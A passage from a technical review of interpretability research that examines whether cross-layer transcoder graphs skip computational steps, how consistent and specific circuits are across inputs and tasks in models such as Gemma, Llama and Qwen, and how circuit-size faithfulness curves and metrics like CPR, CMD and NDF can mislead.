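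The most concrete example from a real model is the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with a probability near 100%. In the graph built from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late latents produce this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with memory of the licence. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph instead suggests pure memorisation, because it contains a latent for "sell" words and one for the commas in this particular list, both connected mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1.

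Lange and colleagues then tested whether the verb-list latents generalize to new prompts. The latents activated in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT.

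This is good evidence that the CLT graph leaves out something Gemma uses. It is less certain that the sparsity penalty is to blame. A commenter on the study suggested that the CLT had missed one feature, as any dictionary may. The researchers also report that CLTs do badly on memorised text for reasons they cannot yet explain, and they acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

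*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, weakly supports the same conclusion. It again uses the task about the years of a war, in GPT-2 small. The neurons already known to perform this task promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The team traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" through a CLT, then checked the most influential latents on about 100 starting years. Some hardly depended on the starting year. The top contributor to the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Others were extremely narrow, including one that affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711.

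The narrow latents resemble entries in a lookup table, as the skipping account predicts. But feature splitting would also produce narrow latents, and latents chosen from a single prompt are likely to include some that are specific to that prompt. Goodfire suggest that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The CLT also revealed structure nobody was looking for, such as a latent that promotes even years after odd ones and is otherwise active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

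### Does a missing step matter?

One objection to the toy model is that a single layer could compute the function, so a one-step circuit is a legitimate description of it. Four neurons would be enough, one for each true input. The neuron for (1, −1, 1, −1) would be

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. On all 16 inputs, the sum of the four neurons equals i. But they do not agree everywhere. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the two-step network has e = 2 and gives i = 1, while all four one-step neurons give 0. A commenter proposed testing the trained CLT on inputs of this kind, since a disagreement there would make the toy result more persuasive.

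The same commenter cares about unfaithful circuits only to the extent that they mispredict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange's team replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school are different procedures that give the same result for every pair of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about CLTs: if two mechanisms give the same output in every test, a criterion based on outputs rates them as equally faithful, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

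The commenter's standard may be enough if the goal is only to forecast outputs, but it is too weak for monitoring or editing the model's intermediate conclusions. In the toy network, zeroing e, f, g and h changes the answer, although the CLT circuit predicts no change. Such interventions can distinguish two circuits that give the same output on every ordinary input. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise expect a replacement model to respond to perturbations as the original does, and treat this as a separate requirement from accurately reconstructing the MLP outputs.

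If the penalty is the cause, changing it should help. The researchers' preferred fix, which they had not tried, is to add up the lengths of a latent's vectors instead of joining them first, so that writing to nine layers would give a total of 9r. A commenter who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers, and found the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The trial was informal, but it counts against the simple version of the explanation. The change may have made little difference because the tanh had already levelled off for most latents, in which case how length is measured would not matter much.

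Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would cut the number of layer pairs that need their own vectors from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. A latent could still skip steps within its five layers.

### Perturbing both models

When Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, they warned that a CLT could reconstruct its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function from the original model's. To test for this, they perturb the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

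The main quantitative test ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. Influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of latents identically. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. Influence also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

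A correlation of 0.72 makes the graphs a useful guide to which latents affect which others. It is weaker evidence about skipped steps, partly because the test uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether one latent promotes or suppresses another. More importantly, researchers can ablate only the latents that the CLT has. In the toy network, the CLT has no layer-1 latent to ablate, so the test would not detect the missing step.

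The tests also confirm direct edges almost automatically. With attention patterns held fixed, an edge from A to B is defined as the linear effect of what A writes on what B reads, so changing A in the original model produces nearly that effect. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, the informative result is whether suppressing A also weakens C.

CLT latents are awkward to ablate because each writes to many layers. Suppose a latent writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the output of layer 2 affects the output of layer 3. Changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, so changing both counts part of the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them fixed, then letting the later layers run normally. But the MLPs within that range can then no longer affect one another, so the ablation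 would not reveal a skipped step there.

Some of the case studies test downstream effects, with encouraging results. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed latents for a final 6, the latents for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5 also weakened, while those for the approximate size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The CLT kept real intermediate steps here, as it did with Texas between Dallas and Austin, so CLTs tend to skip steps but don't always do so.

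A broader test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers perturbed both models at one token, for example by changing an early latent or adding a random direction to the residual stream, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer on, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the changes were the same size, a cosine of 0.8 would give an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at that distance the replacement model could have the size of the response right and only the direction somewhat wrong.

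The disagreement compounds over further layers. The directions drift apart gradually, and the sizes can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes go wrong because the replacement model keeps its normalisation fixed. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse, although they reconstruct activations better. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that one latent affects another a few layers later, but a claim that spans most of the network needs its own experiment.

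Per-layer transcoders did not clearly do better than CLTs on this test. Their changes pointed in the right direction about as often as those of CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer transcoders. If merging layers made CLTs much less faithful, the gap would probably be clearer. But per-layer transcoders have their own faults, and a long chain of small errors may do as much harm as a missing step. The test also averages over many perturbations, so it could miss a few skipped steps that matter a great deal for particular answers.

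### Telling joint work from successive steps

To judge whether a merge is legitimate, Lange and colleagues distinguish layers that compute a feature jointly from layers that perform successive steps. Layers compute a feature jointly if they act like one large MLP, each adding to the same direction without depending on what the others add. They perform successive steps if a later layer reads what an earlier one computed and turns it into something else.

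This suggests two checks. The first is to test whether the intermediate result lies in a different subspace from the final one, as e, f, g and h do in the toy network. The second is to cut the link between the layers and see whether the behaviour breaks. This requires hiding the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer while leaving it in the stream for the rest of the model. Ablating a neuron is not enough, because that removes its contribution to every later layer.

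Suppose again that layers 3 to 6 each add the plural-subject direction at strength 0.25. If they work jointly, hiding layer 3's contribution from layers 4 to 6 changes nothing, and the total is still 1. But if the later layers amplify what layer 3 wrote, they add nothing once it is hidden, and the total falls to 0.25.

| Relation between the layers | Direction they write | After cutting the link |
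|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | The same | Feature keeps its strength |
| Amplification | The same | Feature weakens |
| Successive steps | Different | Later result is lost |

Amplification is harder to judge because the two checks give conflicting results. The later layers add no new information, but they depend on the earlier one, so the merged graph gets the causal structure wrong. A sensible test, which Gao and colleagues used on their bracket circuit, is to replace the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier one. The Copenhagen latents would probably pass. The Denmark latents represent a separate conclusion, and because the two groups reinforce each other, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins.

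Both checks are easy in the toy network because every value has its own axis. In a language model, features share directions, so finding the one that carries the intermediate result requires a dictionary. A CLT that has skipped the step will not supply that direction. Per-layer transcoders or neurons can, which is a good reason to build both kinds of graph for any behaviour that matters.

A feature's direction can also drift from layer to layer. If it turned by 20 degrees at each layer, it would be 80 degrees from its starting point after four layers, with a cosine similarity of only 0.17, and the first check would count one persisting feature as two. Self-repair can cause the opposite error in the second check. If other units compensate when the link is cut, the behaviour survives, and successive steps appear to be parts of a single joint step. Lange and colleagues cut the link only in their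 toy network, and their analysis leaves out attention, through which many of a language model's intermediate results have to pass from one token to another.

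## Does one circuit describe a behaviour across inputs and tasks?

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but people usually want to know something more general, such as how a model adds numbers. One circuit can explain that only if roughly the same units are used for every sum. The circuit also has to differ from the circuits for other tasks. If its units matter just as much for science questions, finding them explains little about addition.

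Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these two properties consistency and specificity. They measured both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

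### Measuring recurrence

For each example i, Li and Subramani score every unit by attribution and keep the top K per cent as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least P per cent of the 1,000 example circuits. The measure of consistency is

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where the bars stand for the number of units. Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}, and P is 50. Only a and b appear in at least half of them. They make up two of the four units in the first example, two in the second and one in the third, so reuse is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 42%.

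For specificity, the researchers compare ablations. For a task A,

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A from ablating another task's circuit)

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means addition depends on its own circuit no more than on the others.

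A third measure, necessity, tests whether the circuit matters. It is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of components with the same size and mix of types, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

Li and Subramani applied these measures to whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), of which the models have 234 to 1,188, and to MLP neurons, of which they have 229,376 to 350,208. They also used two attribution methods. One, called EAP-IG, is based on integrated gradients, and the other is relevance patching (RelP). With K at 10 and P at 50, they found:

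| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific, and the opposite is true of neuron circuits. This held whether the researchers ablated units by setting their activations to zero or to their average.

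Component circuits are consistent partly because there are so few components. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with the top 10% of its components has room for 24. EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks so highly that they make up more than 90% of the circuits in both Gemma models. When nearly all 24 places go to the same 26 blocks, any two circuits have to be almost identical, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six task circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One of these heads sends about three quarters of its attention to the start-of-text marker. The model therefore probably needs much of the shared circuit for almost any task.

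When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, accuracy usually fell about as much on the other tasks as on the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its own components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%.

Neuron reuse of 3.9% is low but well above chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, so reuse would be practically zero. The few neurons that recur are also very important to most of the tasks. A neuron circuit therefore seems to have a small core shared across a task's examples, while most of its neurons vary from example to example.

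### Latents recur only slightly more often

Latents might be expected to have higher reuse than neurons, since each is meant to match one feature. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with published SAEs on the residual stream, which have 425,984 latents in total. Mean reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Latent reuse was 22% for the indirect-object task and 29% for the colour questions, but only 2% to 5% for logic and the science questions. Component reuse in the same model was at least 91% on every task.

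Latent circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. But a circuit with a large gap can still affect other tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55% to 72% on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26% to 31%.

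The indirect-object task shows one reason latents do not recur. Its circuit has 256 latents that appear in at least half of the examples, yet ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents instead reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from example to example. Separate dictionary latents for "Mary" and "John" would produce this pattern. The mechanism could then be the same in every sentence even though its most important nodes change.

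Feature splitting could also lower reuse, so the researchers tried dictionaries with four times as many latents. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition, which suggests that splitting isn't the main cause of low reuse, but they tested only the three tasks with the highest reuse. Logic is a poor test in this model because Gemma-2-2B gets only 51% of the held-out true-or-false questions right, so there is hardly any behaviour for a circuit to explain.

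### Are latent circuits ten times smaller?

Latent circuits for tasks in Gemma-2-2B had 226 latents on average, while neuron circuits with similar necessity and specificity had 2,242 neurons. This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, who found that neuron circuits can be as sparse as latent circuits.

However, these sizes come from keeping a fixed percentage of units, not from matching the circuits' performance. For neurons, the top 10% is taken from all 239,616, which gives about 24,000 per example. For latents, it is taken from those that receive a score, which are the ones whose activation differs between the two contrasting inputs. Each example has between 10,700 and 31,100 of these, so its circuit contains about 1,100 to 3,100 latents. The neuron circuits are therefore 8 to 22 times larger even before recurrence across examples is considered. If a similar share of neurons and latents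 recurred, this rule alone could produce the tenfold difference.

A fair comparison would enlarge both circuits until they reached the same faithfulness, then count their units. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement. Li and Subramani measured the damage from removing a circuit, which does not show how much of the behaviour the circuit can reproduce alone. They also used latents from the residual stream, which includes the output of attention heads, while Arora and colleagues used latents from the MLP outputs. So the claim that neurons are as sparse as latents is still supported for agreement but untested on these six tasks.

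The fixed percentage also makes low reuse hard to interpret. Suppose that the same 200 neurons have large effects on every example, while the other 23,800 in each example's circuit have tiny effects and change completely from one example to the next. Reuse would then be 200 / 24,000, or less than 1%, even though the important neurons stayed the same. Even in the study's smallest circuits, which contain 1% of the neurons (about 2,400 in Gemma-2-2B), those 200 neurons would give a reuse of only 8%. The agreement circuit of Arora and colleagues, a fixed list of about 200 neurons that also worked on new sentences from the same templates, shows that a stable circuit can exist even if most units with a measurable effect do not recur.

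### Moving a circuit to another version of its task

Instead of counting shared units, one can find a circuit on one set of prompts and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. The indirect-object sentences, for instance, could involve two people or three, and names or single letters. The circuits consisted of the top 5% of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. For versions i and j,

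shortfall = (faithfulness on j of the circuit found on j) − (faithfulness on j of the circuit found on i)

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got from resampling the test prompts. Across the three models, they compared 136 pairs of versions:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
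| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Contents of boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from one task, in which the model reads sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name the contents of a given box. The circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

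If a circuit for one version of a task works on another version, but not the other way around, that is weak evidence that the two use separate mechanisms, because the harder version may need everything the easier one does and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two numbers failed on three.

In Qwen, the box circuits depend on where the right answer appears in the list. The circuit for the first item has a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first item and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions share 60% to 76% of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth share 41%. This gradual decline could come from one mechanism whose parts change with position, or from two mechanisms that contribute in varying proportions.

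The number of shared edges predicted transfer poorly. Pairs that transferred in neither direction shared a median of 45% of their combined edges, compared with 55% for pairs that transferred one way and 54% for pairs that transferred both ways.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a single faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of addition and box prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama:

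| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit matches or beats each one on that circuit's own task. About 15% of the mixed circuit's edges appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. The researchers knew they had mixed two tasks. If a model used two mechanisms on a dataset labelled as one task, a search would return a similar combination, and its high faithfulness would not reveal the mixture.

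### Arithmetic and language

If circuits reflect what a model is doing, unrelated abilities should have different circuits. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They designed some of the tasks to separate the ability from the wording. In one, the model calculates 2 * 1 + 3; in another, it calculates the same expression written in words; and in a third, it converts the expression from digits to words without calculating it.

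The circuits depended more on the task than on the symbols. Calculations in digits and in words had similar circuits, while calculating a sum and spelling it out had different ones. Arithmetic circuits did poorly on language tasks such as subject-verb agreement, and language circuits did poorly on arithmetic. Even two tasks that both involve grouping did not share a circuit. One was to say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" is calculated first, and the other was to find the head word of the innermost phrase in sentences such as "many students study".

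The separation was similar for circuits with the top 2.5% and the top 5% of edges. In Qwen3-8B, it became clearer when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on each task. In particular, the circuits for spelling out sums became less useful for other tasks, probably because the fixed-size circuits had included edges that are unnecessary for spelling.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that component circuits for addition and science questions overlap heavily. One reason is that edges are a finer unit than components, since two tasks can use the same MLP block but connect it differently. The tests also differ, because Kisako and colleagues keep one task's circuit and check whether it is enough for another task, while Li and Subramani remove it and check whether the other task still works. If addition needs components 1, 2 and 3, and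 agreement needs 1, 2 and 4, neither circuit is enough for the other task, so the first test makes them look separate. Ablating either circuit breaks both tasks, so the second test makes them look shared. Anyone who wants to disable one ability without harming another needs the ablation test.

Kisako and colleagues warn against taking low overlap between circuits as evidence that they are independent, because a few edges with large effects may serve several tasks while making up only a small part of each circuit.

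### Several circuits for the same inputs

Even a fixed set of inputs may not determine a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 parts of it compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits allowed, on average, about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

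The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they did not count the largest circuits. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, the number of explanations fell as a small network was trained to compute more functions at once, up to about four. Language models use their neurons for many tasks, so counts from single-task networks may exaggerate the problem.

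The test in these experiments is also lenient. A circuit passes if it produces the right outputs alone, so two circuits can count separately even if they differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the output. Méloux and colleagues also didn't require that ablating a circuit destroy the behaviour, which would have ruled out some of the alternatives. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't fully solve the problem, because an entirely different explanation may need only one more node. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Finding out which steps the model takes still requires a way to choose between explanations.

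*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search for alternative circuits for the same behaviour in language models. The search runs several times, with a penalty on structure shared between circuits from different runs. The resulting circuits overlap little, yet each is small, faithful and complete. This is surprising, because if a separate circuit is enough on its own, the behaviour should survive the ablation of the other. For both to be complete, either the few edges they share must be indispensable, or the rest of the model must push the output away from the right answer once one circuit is missing. If the shared edges are indispensable, they are probably the best place to start an explanation. The paper attributes the many alternatives to superposition.

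### Every subset of twelve neurons

When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz (2026) tested how many neurons such an effect requires in three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). Each question has two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step, "Simba". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

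Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone.

Such alternatives do not have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the balance between the two answers by 0.6 logits, and the shifts add up. If the right answer leads by 2 logits, any four neurons can change the answer, so the 12 can be divided into three groups that each do so. If it leads by 5 logits and the neurons behave exactly as before, the change takes nine of them, and any two groups of nine share at least six neurons.

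Yavuz's results are consistent with this. The effects were close to additive. Subsets with no neuron in common existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast is tentative. All the alternatives also come from the same 12 neurons, and the experiments change activations only at the last token, so Yavuz could have missed other routes to the answer.

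The selected neurons kept their roles when Yavuz reworded the question. The ranking of all the subsets by effect correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 with the original ranking. On a question about something else, the same 12 neurons typically reduced the right answer's lead by only 9% to 18%, compared with more than 150% on their own question. A 100% reduction is enough to remove the lead. All the questions belong to the same two-step task, but the neurons that matter seem to depend on the facts involved.

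High recurrence can also be misleading. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that helped to answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% and had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same every time. The neurons provide a constant that the model relies on, and nothing suggests that they carry information about any particular city. They would pass a test of consistency, but they don't explain how the model identifies Paris as the capital of France.

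### Why units do not recur

Low recurrence has at least four possible explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy attribution | Rank units by real ablations instead of estimates | Recurrence rises |
| Interchangeable latents | Group latents with the same role before counting | Recurrence rises and the specificity gap stays large |
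| Several mechanisms | Group examples by the units they use | Recurrence rises within groups, and circuits fail on other groups |
| Distributed computation | Make all three corrections, then enlarge the circuit | Recurrence stays low, and faithfulness rises only gradually |

Noise in the attribution estimates probably explains some of the instability. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two attribution methods chose component circuits that shared only 23% of their combined units, and neuron circuits that shared 16%. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods cannot both rank the same effects accurately, though they may be sensitive to different things. Yavuz measured the effects of real interventions and found them very stable across rewordings, which also suggests that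 some of the instability seen elsewhere comes from the estimates. Ablating a few hundred of the highest-ranked neurons on each example could test this.

There is good evidence that latents are interchangeable in some cases, such as the "say 'during'" latents that Ameisen and colleagues found in Haiku. The name latents in the indirect-object task are a related case because they do the same job for different names. Groups of such latents should recur across circuits more often than single latents do, but any group will recur if it is broad enough. An MLP block, for example, is a group of thousands of neurons that recurs in nearly every circuit because it is involved in nearly every task. A grouping is informative only if ablating each group still harms its own task more than other tasks.

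To look for several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues automatically clustered examples using compressed lists of the edges that accounted for 99% of each example's attribution. When they mixed examples from different tasks, each cluster contained only one task. The clusters also separated the two versions in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits were clearly faithful to different versions, while random groups showed this division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Several mechanisms could plausibly explain the results for a few pairs, but this method can't show how common they are.

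Distributed computation is the hardest of the four explanations to establish, because it requires ruling out the other three. The stable circuit that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement is evidence against it in that task. The science questions are less settled. Their latent reuse was only 2% to 5%, but each question requires different facts, so a model could use the same procedure every time and still activate different latents. Asking a single science question in hundreds of wordings could test this. If the same latents recur across the wordings, the low reuse comes mainly from the variety of the questions. If they do not recur, even with real ablations and grouped latents, the computation for that question is probably distributed.

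## Measuring when a circuit has stopped being useful

The most direct way to measure whether a computation is distributed is to test circuits of many sizes and plot faithfulness against size. If the computation is distributed, faithfulness should rise only gradually as the circuit grows, as it does when a hundred units share an effect equally. If faithfulness is 0.90 with 50 units and 0.93 with 500, the curve levels off near 50, and someone who reads only those 50 units misses little. If faithfulness is instead 0.1 with 50 units, 0.3 with 500 and 0.6 with 5,000, the curve doesn't level off, and any circuit small enough to read leaves out most of the behaviour.

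### Turning the curve into a score

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues reduces each curve to two numbers. Let k be the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains, and f(k) its faithfulness at that size. Then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark measures faithfulness at a few sizes and approximates both areas with a sum. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may be more useful for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including behaviour that nobody wants. CMD is therefore closer to what a feature circuit is for.

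Neither area shows the shape of the curve. If faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, CMD is 0.5. CMD is also 0.5 if a few edges bring faithfulness to 0.5 and it stays there until the circuit is almost the whole model. In the first case, the mechanism is diffuse, while in the second, a few edges explain half the behaviour.

The areas also give little weight to circuits small enough for a person to read. Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 edges between its attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit that becomes perfectly faithful at 1% of them has about 3,900 edges, and one that becomes so at 0.1% has about 390. If faithfulness is 0 below those sizes, the circuits' CMD scores are 0.01 and 0.001, which look almost the same, although the difference in size matters a great deal to someone reading the circuits.

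CMD has another fault when some units oppose the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method which correctly identifies these units will add them to the circuit early, because their effects are large, and so get a worse score. Suppose four units contribute 2, 2, 2 and −3 logits, for a total of 3. Ranking them by absolute size puts the opposing unit first. Faithfulness is then −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1 as the circuit grows, and its average distance from 1 is 1.0. Leaving the opposing unit until last gives 0.67, 1.33, 2 and 1, with an average distance of 0.42. The second ranking scores better even though the first correctly orders the units by size of effect. This matters if opposing units are as common as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's results suggest.

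The benchmark's measure of circuit size can also mislead. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one of the d dimensions of its output counts as 1/d of those edges. If an MLP block has 300 outgoing edges and a 1,000-dimensional output, a circuit with 50 of those dimensions has a size of 15 edges, but a reader still has to label 50 dimensions. As Arora and colleagues point out, the benchmark's circuits are coarser than feature circuits because their nodes are attention heads and MLPs. A circuit could score well with a handful of MLP blocks, even if each has thousands of neurons that all contribute a little.

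### When the search causes the slow climb

A curve depends on how well the search ranked the units. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, such as one multiple-choice question from the exam-question collection MMLU. Their circuits consist of edges between the model's own attention heads and MLP blocks.

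They first had to change the measure of faithfulness, which becomes unstable for single prompts. Its denominator is the difference between the model's result on the real prompt and on a corrupted one, and on some prompts that difference is tiny. In one example, the full model preferred the right option by −0.04 (it slightly preferred the wrong ones), its preference on the corrupted prompt was −0.16, and a circuit's preference was 0.10. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2, although the circuit and the model disagree about the answer. Wu and Barez use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) instead:

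NDF = 1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|, 1 )

Here m(M) is the model's result on the real prompt, m(M′) is its result on the corrupted prompt, and m(C) is the circuit's result on the real prompt. NDF treats overshooting and undershooting alike and always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the circuit misses the model's result by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12 between the model's results on the two prompts, so NDF is 0. The disadvantage of the cap is that a circuit that barely fails gets the same score as one that fails badly.

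A standard search based on integrated gradients needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the model, to reach an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Wu and Barez reached 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. They wrote nine paraphrases of each question, ran the same search on all ten versions, and kept whichever circuit best reproduced the model's answer to the original question. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, their method gave an NDF of 0.4 with 5,000 edges, which the standard search did not reach even with 300,000. A large circuit from the standard search can therefore look like strong evidence of a diffuse mechanism even when a much smaller circuit reaches the same NDF.

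Scoring ten circuits on a question and reporting the best score inflates the result. As a control, Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits. Its NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck alone does not explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000. They also compared seven circuits of 500 edges each for one indirect-object sentence in GPT-2 small. All seven shared 66 edges, but most of each circuit varied with the wording used to find it.

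A size curve therefore gives an upper limit on the number of units a behaviour needs, under one kind of ablation. A sharp bend is good evidence that a small circuit is enough. A slow climb can mean that the mechanism is diffuse, that the ranking is noisy, or that the units are badly chosen, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. A compact circuit is also not necessarily readable, because five thousand edges is a small part of the model but far too many for a person to follow.

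### What another hundred nodes buys

For attribution graphs, the usual curve plots the completeness score against the number of nodes left after pruning. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give four points on this curve for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG". For each point, they keep a different share of the total influence on the output and count the removed nodes as errors.

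| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

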